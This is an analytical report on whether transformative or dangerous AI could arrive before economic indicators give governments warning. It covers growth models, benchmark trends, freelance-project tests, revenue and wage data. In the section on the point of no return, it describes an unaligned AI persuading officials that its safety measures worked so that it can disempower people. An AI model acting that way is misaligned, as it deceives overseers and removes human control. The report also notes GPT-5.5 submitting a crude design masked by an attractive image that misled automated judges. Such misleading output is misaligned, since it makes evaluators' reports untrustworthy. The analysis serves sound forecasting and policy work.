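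Jones and Tonetti project that if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, economic growth will pass 6 per cent by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. So if progress is fast enough, weak links slow the acceleration, but it is still visible. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They estimated which tasks machines had taken over in the past by asking an AI research tool, a step they call "heroic".

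Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists' view that such bottlenecks are serious. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports a 2040 growth rate of 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario but predicts at least 30 per cent, partly from expecting earlier automation.

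AI could quickly become dangerous even if economic growth stays slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that automating one link in a production chain brings limited benefits, but damaging one can do great harm. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering might add a few per cent to GDP and still enable someone to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

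### Systems that developers keep for themselves

AI research is a tiny part of the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put annual spending on AI software research at about $20 billion in 2023, or 0.02 per cent of world output. Even if spending were twenty times as large, AI could take over all of this work with little effect on national statistics.

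Automating AI research could speed up progress everywhere else. Aschenbrenner thinks that millions of automated researchers could very plausibly compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and then solve whatever still prevented AI from doing other jobs. That prospect is why, as Davidson warned, a developer might put improving its systems ahead of selling them. Davidson also expects AI to face fewer obstacles in AI research than elsewhere, because regulation is likely to be lighter and developers know their own work well. He therefore expects AI's effect on this research to follow its capability closely, even while the rest of the economy lags.

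The delay between internal use and release matters most when progress is fast. Suppose that AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent at a steady rate over three years, and that the developer releases each system a year after it starts using it internally. When the developer reaches 100 per cent, its customers can buy a system that does about 73 per cent of tasks. If the same progress takes one year, they have only a 20 per cent system, and almost none of the change could have appeared in revenue or employment.

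Money is the main reason to doubt that developers would hold back so much. Davidson thinks even a company that strongly preferred internal use would sell the easiest applications, for the income and to attract investors. If the leading companies did not, others might specialise in selling AI to the wider economy. This argument is weaker if governments pay for the research. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* raises the possibility of a cold war between great powers in which most of the world's best AI research is not for sale.

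### Regulation, caution and the two clocks

Adoption may also lag because people choose to go slowly. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation or social choices could easily delay AI in medicine and law. Davidson expects caution, and gives the example that people would resist letting AI run the government.

He estimates that capability would take about three years to go from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, and that aligned AI would take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent.

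If deployment follows a straight line, it rises by 7.5 percentage points a year. If both clocks start together, AI is doing

20 + 3 × 7.5 = 42.5 per cent

of tasks when capability is complete. If it takes firms two years after the arrival of 20%-AI to reach 20 per cent deployment, only one year of further growth fits in before capability is complete, and the figure is 27.5 per cent. Adoption often starts slowly and speeds up later, in which case both figures are too high.

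Both figures imply a large economic footprint. If automating a fifth of cognitive tasks is worth $10 trillion a year, automating 27.5 per cent is worth nearly $14 trillion, which economists would notice. The delay still shortens the warning, because in the second case AI passes 20 per cent deployment only one year before capability is complete. A government that needs twelve months to act would have no time to collect and publish the data first. For full capability to arrive with little economic footprint, delays would have to be longer or progress faster. If capability took one year instead of three and deployment again started two years late, full capability would arrive while AI was doing less than a fifth of the work.

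Davidson estimates about a 15 per cent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when the first AI able to disempower humanity appears. This sum is about 3 per cent of world output and corresponds to automating roughly 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. He does not count work that AI does within AI research. For comparison, he cites estimates that AI revenue in 2023 was between $10 billion and $100 billion.

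His main reason for not giving a higher estimate is the large gap in capability between the two milestones. He expects AI to be able to do more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it can disempower humanity. Companies are also trying hard to make AI economically useful, while many people are trying to prevent it from taking over. Finally, he thought human-level AI was unlikely before 2030, by which time AI might already be adding $3 trillion a year. People who expect it sooner cannot rely on that reason and should probably give a higher estimate.

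He calls this estimate especially fragile. It also concerns only the order of events, so the other 85 per cent includes cases where AI reaches $3 trillion just a few months before the danger, leaving most governments too little time to respond.

### Growth and the point of no return

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo makes a broader argument against using GDP as the warning. One set of AI abilities will speed up economic growth after some delay, and another set will lead to the point of no return after a different delay. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

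He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers in many jobs, while a single system costing $1 million a day to run might be enough to direct a political faction. Faster growth also requires companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

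An unaligned AI might deprive its opponents of their chance to act without openly seizing power, if it could persuade officials that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Kokotajlo suspects that persuading them would be much easier than accelerating the world economy, since some respected people would probably be saying the same things already. People could also bring about the point of no return themselves, for example by using AI for persuasion until the public could no longer reason well about the risks.

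His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose culture would dominate the world. The industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850, about 150 years after 1700. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, which would shrink that 150-year gap to between 18 months and 15 years.

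The European conquests show that power can shift before economic growth rises. But the Europeans conquered with ships and guns, while steam engines and factories later raised growth, so the conquests offer little evidence about which change comes first when one technology drives both. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. AI products may also spread faster than steam engines did, because a developer can update software for millions of users at once. Growth could then respond before much stronger systems exist.

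Kokotajlo gives no probability that the point of no return will come first. Davidson's 15 per cent is a rough guide, but it probably understates the chance that AI able to disempower humanity arrives before growth visibly changes. If AI added $3 trillion to annual world output over five years, it would raise annual growth by only about 0.6 percentage points, which economists could easily miss or attribute to something else.

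### Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion"

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the most extreme version of a quiet arrival in its essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). In what it calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement, and the world suddenly faces superintelligent systems. The breakthrough might supply a single missing ability, such as learning on the job. Governments and other institutions would still look much as they do now.

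The essay contrasts this with two other paths. In one, increasingly capable AI drives growth across many industries, makes many people redundant and becomes a major political issue before the intelligence explosion begins. In the other, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. A government could expect plenty of economic warning on the first path, but on the second the early signs might appear more in public debate than in employment or output.

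Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because a world much like the present one is easier to imagine than one that AI has already transformed. Its December 2025 essay gives two main reasons for doubting the path. First, large discontinuities are rare in the history of technology, so systems somewhat short of human level should already be able to change a great deal. Second, the AI systems that existed at the time already seemed close to being able to power important transformations. Forethought accepts that adoption may be slow, but expects it to be swift in some cases once a system is good enough.

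These are good reasons to doubt that a breakthrough will come without any warning, but they are weaker against the other mechanisms, most of which work even when capability rises smoothly. Systems can be capable of transforming an industry for years while firms wait for something easier to install or regulators restrict their use. Aschenbrenner also predicts roughly this kind of rapid adoption after systems pass a quality threshold, which would leave little time between the first strong economic signal and widespread automation.

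Forethought takes the silent path seriously and calls it unusually perilous. It suggests that anyone who expects this path should prioritize automating safety research, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. It also suggests that people may be able to change which path the world takes. If the silent path is likely but not inevitable, funders and developers could speed up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, such as tools that help people coordinate, so that society has them before the most dangerous systems arrive.

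## What measurements show about gradual and abrupt progress

Researchers can test how suddenly AI takes over work by comparing its success rates on short and long tasks. Suppose AI completes nearly every task that takes a person less than an hour and fails nearly every longer one. An improvement that moves the boundary from one hour to ten would let AI complete a large group of new tasks at once, with little notice for the people who do them. If the success rate instead falls only slightly as tasks get longer, the same improvement would raise it a little on tasks of every length.

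*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls abrupt progress a crashing wave and gradual progress a rising tide. The paper, from the MIT FutureTech research group, found mostly rising tides in text-based work. Data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems mainly on software tasks, look more like crashing waves.

### The MIT study of workplace tasks

Mertens and colleagues began with the 18,786 job tasks in the O*NET database. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least 10 per cent of the time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the work. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Half of the examples would take a person more than 2.75 hours.

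The researchers gave these examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated five answers to each example, without knowing that AI had written them. They rated how a manager would view each answer on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant it was usable without edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 per cent of the data they first collected, because of failed attention checks and similar problems, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

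Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 per cent scored 9, which means they were better than an average worker's. The best models available at each date succeeded on about 60 per cent of 1.5-hour tasks in mid-2024 and more than 70 per cent by late 2025.

To measure how quickly success falls with length, the researchers fitted the equation

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

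If *p* is the probability of success, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They are 0 at 50 per cent and about 1.4 at 80 per cent. The slope β is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. It was −0.27 for all models and −0.31 for the leading ones. At a slope of −0.27, if the success rate is 60 per cent on tasks of one length, it is about 53 per cent on tasks ten times as long.

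The slope was steepest in personal care and service occupations, at −0.39, and indistinguishable from zero in about half of the occupational groups. It was almost the same for 2023–2024 models as for 2025 models, so newer models had improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

If this trend continues, the leading models will succeed on most of these tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat that as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, so they cannot tell whether progress has sped up since then.

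### METR's time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits the same kind of curve that the MIT researchers used. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

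METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Horizons doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR calculated these figures before correcting a mistake in its statistical fitting in March 2026. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

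Doubling the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI systems passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so their time horizons grew faster than their underlying ability during those years. This does not explain the growth in horizons beyond 30 minutes.

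The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR said that the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, and called for much longer ones. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a system completes nearly every task, the few remaining failures do not show at what task length its success rate would fall to half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

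This ceiling leaves a serious gap in the evidence about whole jobs, which involve projects much longer than 16 hours. If horizons jumped from 20 hours to 200, researchers could hardly use the existing tasks to distinguish that from a gradual rise.

### The same improvement on two slopes

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its log-odds therefore fell by 1.39 while task length rose 10.7-fold, or 1.03 powers of ten. That gives a slope of

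−1.39 ÷ 1.03 = −1.35

per tenfold increase in length. Mertens and colleagues estimated −1.08 from METR's data on many models. The table shows what happens to a task with 50 per cent success when the task length that AI can handle at any given success rate grows tenfold.

| Data | Slope | Success after a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, all models | −0.27 | 57% |
| MIT, leading models | −0.31 | 58% |
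| METR, many models | −1.08 | 75% |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.35 | 79% |

An employer might hand over the task and check the results at 79 per cent, but would hardly notice the improvement at 58 per cent.

Doubling times hide this difference. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the leading models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's 89 days. But when the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success moves the crossing point a long way, which is why they prefer to measure progress by success rates. The yearly gain on a task of fixed length is

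gain in log-odds = steepness of the slope × tenfold shifts per year

In the MIT data, the log-odds of success for the leading models rise by about 0.4 a year. With METR's 89-day doubling time and its slope for Claude Opus 4.5, they rise by about 1.7 a year. After one year, the success rate on a task that started at 50 per cent would be 60 per cent on the MIT figures and 84 per cent on METR's.

The success rate on a task of fixed length would take about 11 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent at the MIT pace, and just over two and a half years at METR's. Even METR's faster pace would leave time for a twelve-month response if someone measured the rise near its beginning and the trend held.

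However, both curves are averages over many tasks. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single new model could therefore turn constant failure on a particular task into constant success while the average rose smoothly, and the change would be sudden for someone whose job depends on that task.

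### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. METR's set includes tasks that take seconds, which AI almost always completes, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers' estimates of task length are rough, and such errors flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Mixing strong and weak models did not explain it either, since the curves for individual models were also fairly flat.

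They think the kind of task probably matters more. METR's tasks often have a definite answer, such as finding a subtle bug, so one wrong step can ruin the result. A memo or lesson plan can contain a weak paragraph and still be usable. Longer software tasks also tend to have more steps that depend on one another, which steepens the curve, as in the chained jobs described earlier.

The scoring method may also contribute to the gap. A program applies the same test every time, but human raters make mistakes, and random mistakes flatten the curve. If raters gave the wrong verdict 20 per cent of the time, the slope near 50 per cent success would shrink by 40 per cent. Shrinking it from −1.08 to −0.27 would require wrong verdicts in about 37 per cent of cases, not far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Rating errors could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most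 of it.

A flat curve is also weaker evidence of gradual automation than the names of the two patterns suggest. In the MIT data, task length explains very little of the variation in ratings. If length has little to do with how hard these tasks are for AI, the curve will be flat even if AI masters each one abruptly. Average success rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks from nearly every occupational group, which is better evidence for a rising tide.

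### A smooth index and some fast tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates growth of about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, but the index shows no jump since then.

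Scores on individual tests have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026, 30 per cent in late July and 62.7 per cent on 3 September. In log-odds, the score rose by roughly one unit a month both before and after July, which looks more like a very steep but continuous rise than a jump, although anyone who checked only in March and September would have seen a jump. Three scores are too few to be sure, and it is almost impossible to tell from a score of 0.5 per cent how close a system is to doing well.

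All three scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement instead reports 99.9 per cent, using a different harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The same model could therefore score 63 or almost 100 per cent on the same day, so better software around a model can produce a sudden gain without a new model.

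Another measure rose years earlier than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, was 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the model completed nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast.

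The index can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tests rise fast, because it averages abilities that jump at different times. It therefore gives poor warning of any one dangerous ability. A government worried about AI helping with weapons needs a test of that specific ability.

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events that each advanced some measure, in a single step, by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons did so for the power of explosives by weight, and a material discovered in 1987 did so for the maximum temperature at which superconductors work. These cases show that large jumps are possible, but AI Impacts looked for likely examples, so the count does not give the odds of a jump in AI. A jump in a technical measure also need not produce a jump in the economy, and the new superconductor did not change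 industry as much as nuclear weapons changed war.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals had completed on the freelance platform Upwork, including work in architecture, animation, data analysis and audio. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is judged acceptable.

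*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking at 41.3 per cent, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was next at 21.3 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9.

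The rate more than doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which is the clearest sign of abrupt progress on realistic work. If the log-odds kept rising at their average pace since October 2025, the best system would pass 90 per cent of the projects in another nine or ten months, before a government that began a twelve-month response in November could complete it. The extrapolation is crude, since the remaining projects may be the hardest and some of the past gains came from better testing conditions. Scale Labs originally allowed an agent $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission.

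Some progress did not show up in the low early scores. Scale Labs also asks reviewers which of two AI systems did better on a project, and newer systems consistently ranked higher even while nearly all of them failed to satisfy a client. Those rankings would have been a better early warning than the automation rate.

AI judges would be cheaper than human ones but can mislead. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It ranked newer models well but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, when human judges had scored it at 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge has to open the design file to notice that the 3D model is crude, and AI judges are often bad at using design software.

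A flat curve, where success does not fall as tasks get longer, does not guarantee that automation will be slow. Success on the index's projects does not fall with length and may even rise slightly, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not work for this kind of labour. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it fails to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. By the MIT test this is a rising tide, but the automation rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year.

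### From projects to jobs

A drop-in remote worker would need to do more than pass tests like these. Each MIT task fits in one prompt, with no files to open and no colleagues to consult. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking with clients or takes a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they do not think a high score would imply that AI could do a whole profession, because the index's projects are too well defined and self-contained.

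METR is similarly cautious about its own figures. Its human times come from people new to a project, who work more slowly than an established employee, and its tasks have clearer goals than most jobs. It has also found that AI performs much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this problem is large in practice. He says the real internal tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with 80 per cent success lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

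Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared AI with employees more directly by testing six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, although one of them, Fable 5.2, had passed two-fifths of the freelance projects. One small research organisation is a narrow sample, but the result suggests that a system can do a large share of separate projects and still not do a job to an employee's standard.

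The remaining gap could close slowly or quickly. As with chained jobs, success rates multiply, so AI that succeeds on each of ten tasks 70 per cent of the time gets all ten right about 3 per cent of the time. At the 88 to 97 per cent that the MIT trend gives for 2030, it would get all ten right 28 to 74 per cent of the time. That rise would be steep but spread over several years.

A sudden change is more likely if, as on Forethought's silent path, AI lacks just one important ability that these tests barely measure, such as learning a firm's habits over several months. The MIT, METR and freelance data don't rule this out. To anticipate such a change, evaluators would need to place AI systems in real jobs for weeks at a time and record how often people have to step in.

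## What economic indicators can warn of

Governments collect figures on employment, wages and output, and AI companies publish some revenue figures. These figures reflect work that AI does for paying customers, whereas most tests only simulate such work. By late 2026, AI revenue and investment were growing very fast, while AI's effects on total employment and output were still small or disputed. Both the gradual and the abrupt framing are consistent with this pattern, so the figures do not show which one is right.

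The table lists seven indicators in roughly the order in which they should respond to AI. The publication delays are for the United States.

| Indicator | Time to publication | Gradual framing, before full automation | Threshold framing, before full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Weeks, if the company reports it | Grows for years and becomes large relative to wages | May grow fast but stays small relative to wages |
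| Data-centre investment | Weeks, with plans announced earlier | Rises first, and revenue follows | Rises first, and revenue stays far behind |
| Firms' adoption | Weeks | More firms use AI, and each uses it for more work | Many firms use AI for a few things |
| Employment in exposed occupations | About a week for totals, longer for occupations | Falls in one occupation after another | Changes little, then falls in many occupations together |
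| Wages | About a week for averages | Diverge between occupations | Change little |
| Productivity | Over a month after the quarter ends | Speeds up over several years | Changes little |
| GDP | About a month after the quarter ends | Growth rises over several years | Growth stays ordinary |

### Developers' revenue

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year. A company that sells $1 billion of services in a month has a run rate of $12 billion.

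Anthropic's figures became more reliable in November 2026, when it filed accounts to sell shares to the public. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that growth in the second quarter was above 140 per cent.

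OpenAI's revenue figures depend more on unnamed sources, and they conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, later said the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the lower figure partly to different accounting. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, in a story that Hindustan Times also ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A law that applied to developers with a run rate above $60 billion would have covered OpenAI based on the September report but not on Friar's figure.

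The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian news article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Price cuts and unpopular products also affect revenue. The Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's flat autumn revenue largely on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, a use that has little to do with AI replacing office work.

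The two run rates add up to about $130 billion, or 0.1 per cent of world output. Customers may gain much more than they pay, but even ten times as much would be only about an eighth of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson expects 20%-AI could add.

The growth rate is more striking than the level. Anthropic's October run rate was about 2,000 times its 2023 revenue of $41 million, an increase of roughly tenfold a year. However, this growth is within the range Aschenbrenner expected before the drop-in remote worker arrived, so it fits both framings. Fast growth would better support the gradual framing if it continued until AI revenue was a noticeable share of the world's wage bill. At 47 per cent a quarter, the combined figure would reach $3 trillion in about two years, but OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn suggests that this pace may not last.

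Even revenue figures can lag behind capability tests. Anthropic's latest revenue run rate is from nine days before it released Claude Fable 5.2, which topped the Remote Labor Index in November.

### Investment and adoption

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware (2026) published after the companies' first-quarter results.

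Developers have made even larger commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Adding these sums to the $725 billion would count some data centres twice, because Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are among Anthropic's suppliers. The commitments may also not be fulfilled. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside financing and could delay or reduce the agreed capacity if that financing becomes unavailable.

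Payments due soon are a better guide to the demand a company expects than its total commitments. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is most of a year's revenue at its October rate. It could hardly afford this if its sales fell, so its managers must expect demand to last.

Investment far ahead of revenue fits both the threshold and gradual framings. Investors may be paying for future systems that can do whole jobs, as the threshold framing would suggest, but investment also comes first in *GATE*, where automation is gradual.

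The United States Census Bureau measures AI adoption by asking businesses whether they use AI in any of their functions. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50 per cent. The bureau used to ask a narrower question, so comparing answers from before and after the change would exaggerate the growth.

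This series counts a company that uses a chatbot to summarise emails the same as one that has handed its accounts department to AI. Spending per customer gives some idea of the difference. In September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year, about eight times as many as at the end of 2025. That amount is comparable to the cost of an office employee, although a large company could also spend it by giving thousands of people a modest tool. To distinguish the two framings, a survey would have to ask how many hours of work AI does and how many functions it performs without supervision.

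### Jobs for young workers

The best-known sign of an effect on employment comes from Stanford's "Canaries" project. In an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Exposed jobs are those with many tasks that AI could do or help with, such as programming and customer service.

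The cause of the gap is harder to establish than its existence. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy pandemic hiring could also have reduced junior recruitment, especially in software, which is among the most exposed fields. Comparing exposed and unexposed staff within the same company helps rule out a general hiring freeze, which would affect both groups. It cannot rule out the effect of interest rates if they hit programming projects harder than the company's other work.

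Even if AI is responsible for the gap, the gap is consistent with either gradual or abrupt automation. Gradual automation would affect junior staff early because they often do short, well-defined tasks. But an employer that expects AI drop-in remote workers within a few years may also see little point in training graduates now. It would then hire fewer of them because of its forecast, before AI could do their jobs.

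A government watching only the national unemployment rate could miss this change. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and those who stay in education instead of looking for work do not count as unemployed.

### Why wages can mislead

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages could rise until automation is nearly complete. Falling wages may therefore be a late sign that AI is replacing workers.

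Their model divides work into very small tasks and has machines take them over in order of difficulty. As in *GATE*, the tasks are complements. Automation raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Workers stay scarce, and earn more than machines that could do the same work, as long as

K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour in comparable units, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten times as much capital as labour, this condition holds until machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or 91 per cent. After that, a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same work.

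The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to one of their examples, in which capital is fixed at ten times labour and tasks are strong complements.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage (1 = no automation) | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks, then fall by 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. If AI took over another 20 per cent of all tasks each year, this fall would take about five months. Automation proceeds smoothly in this example, but wage data would not give warning of the fall until late.

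Capital would not stay fixed in practice. High returns would attract investment, and more machinery makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on whether saving adds capital fast enough to keep up with automation. If some tasks always remain too difficult for machines, it can. With the values Korinek and Suh use, wages keep rising in the long run as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. But if AI can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

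Korinek and Suh simulate wages with full automation after 20 years and after 5 years. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about 3 years. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages also collapse in that case, but start to recover around year 9, once enough capital has built up. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that full automation was close.

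Average wages can also hide how most workers are doing. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while most workers lose out. The average can also rise because employers have stopped hiring junior staff, who are paid less. Starting pay in exposed occupations would be more informative than the national average.

### Productivity, GDP and Nordhaus's tests

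Productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise if AI helps people do more. But it also moves with the business cycle, because companies may lay off their least productive staff in a recession. Building data centres counts as investment in GDP, so AI can raise GDP before it does any useful work. Kokotajlo argues that the opposite could also happen, with very capable AI existing for some time before growth responds.

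In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) tried to analyse such statistics more systematically. He defines a singularity as a boundary after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, capital can replace workers well enough to take a growing share of income, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

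Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should speed up before a singularity, but according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should also rise towards 100 per cent. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which, according to the post, means not before 2100.

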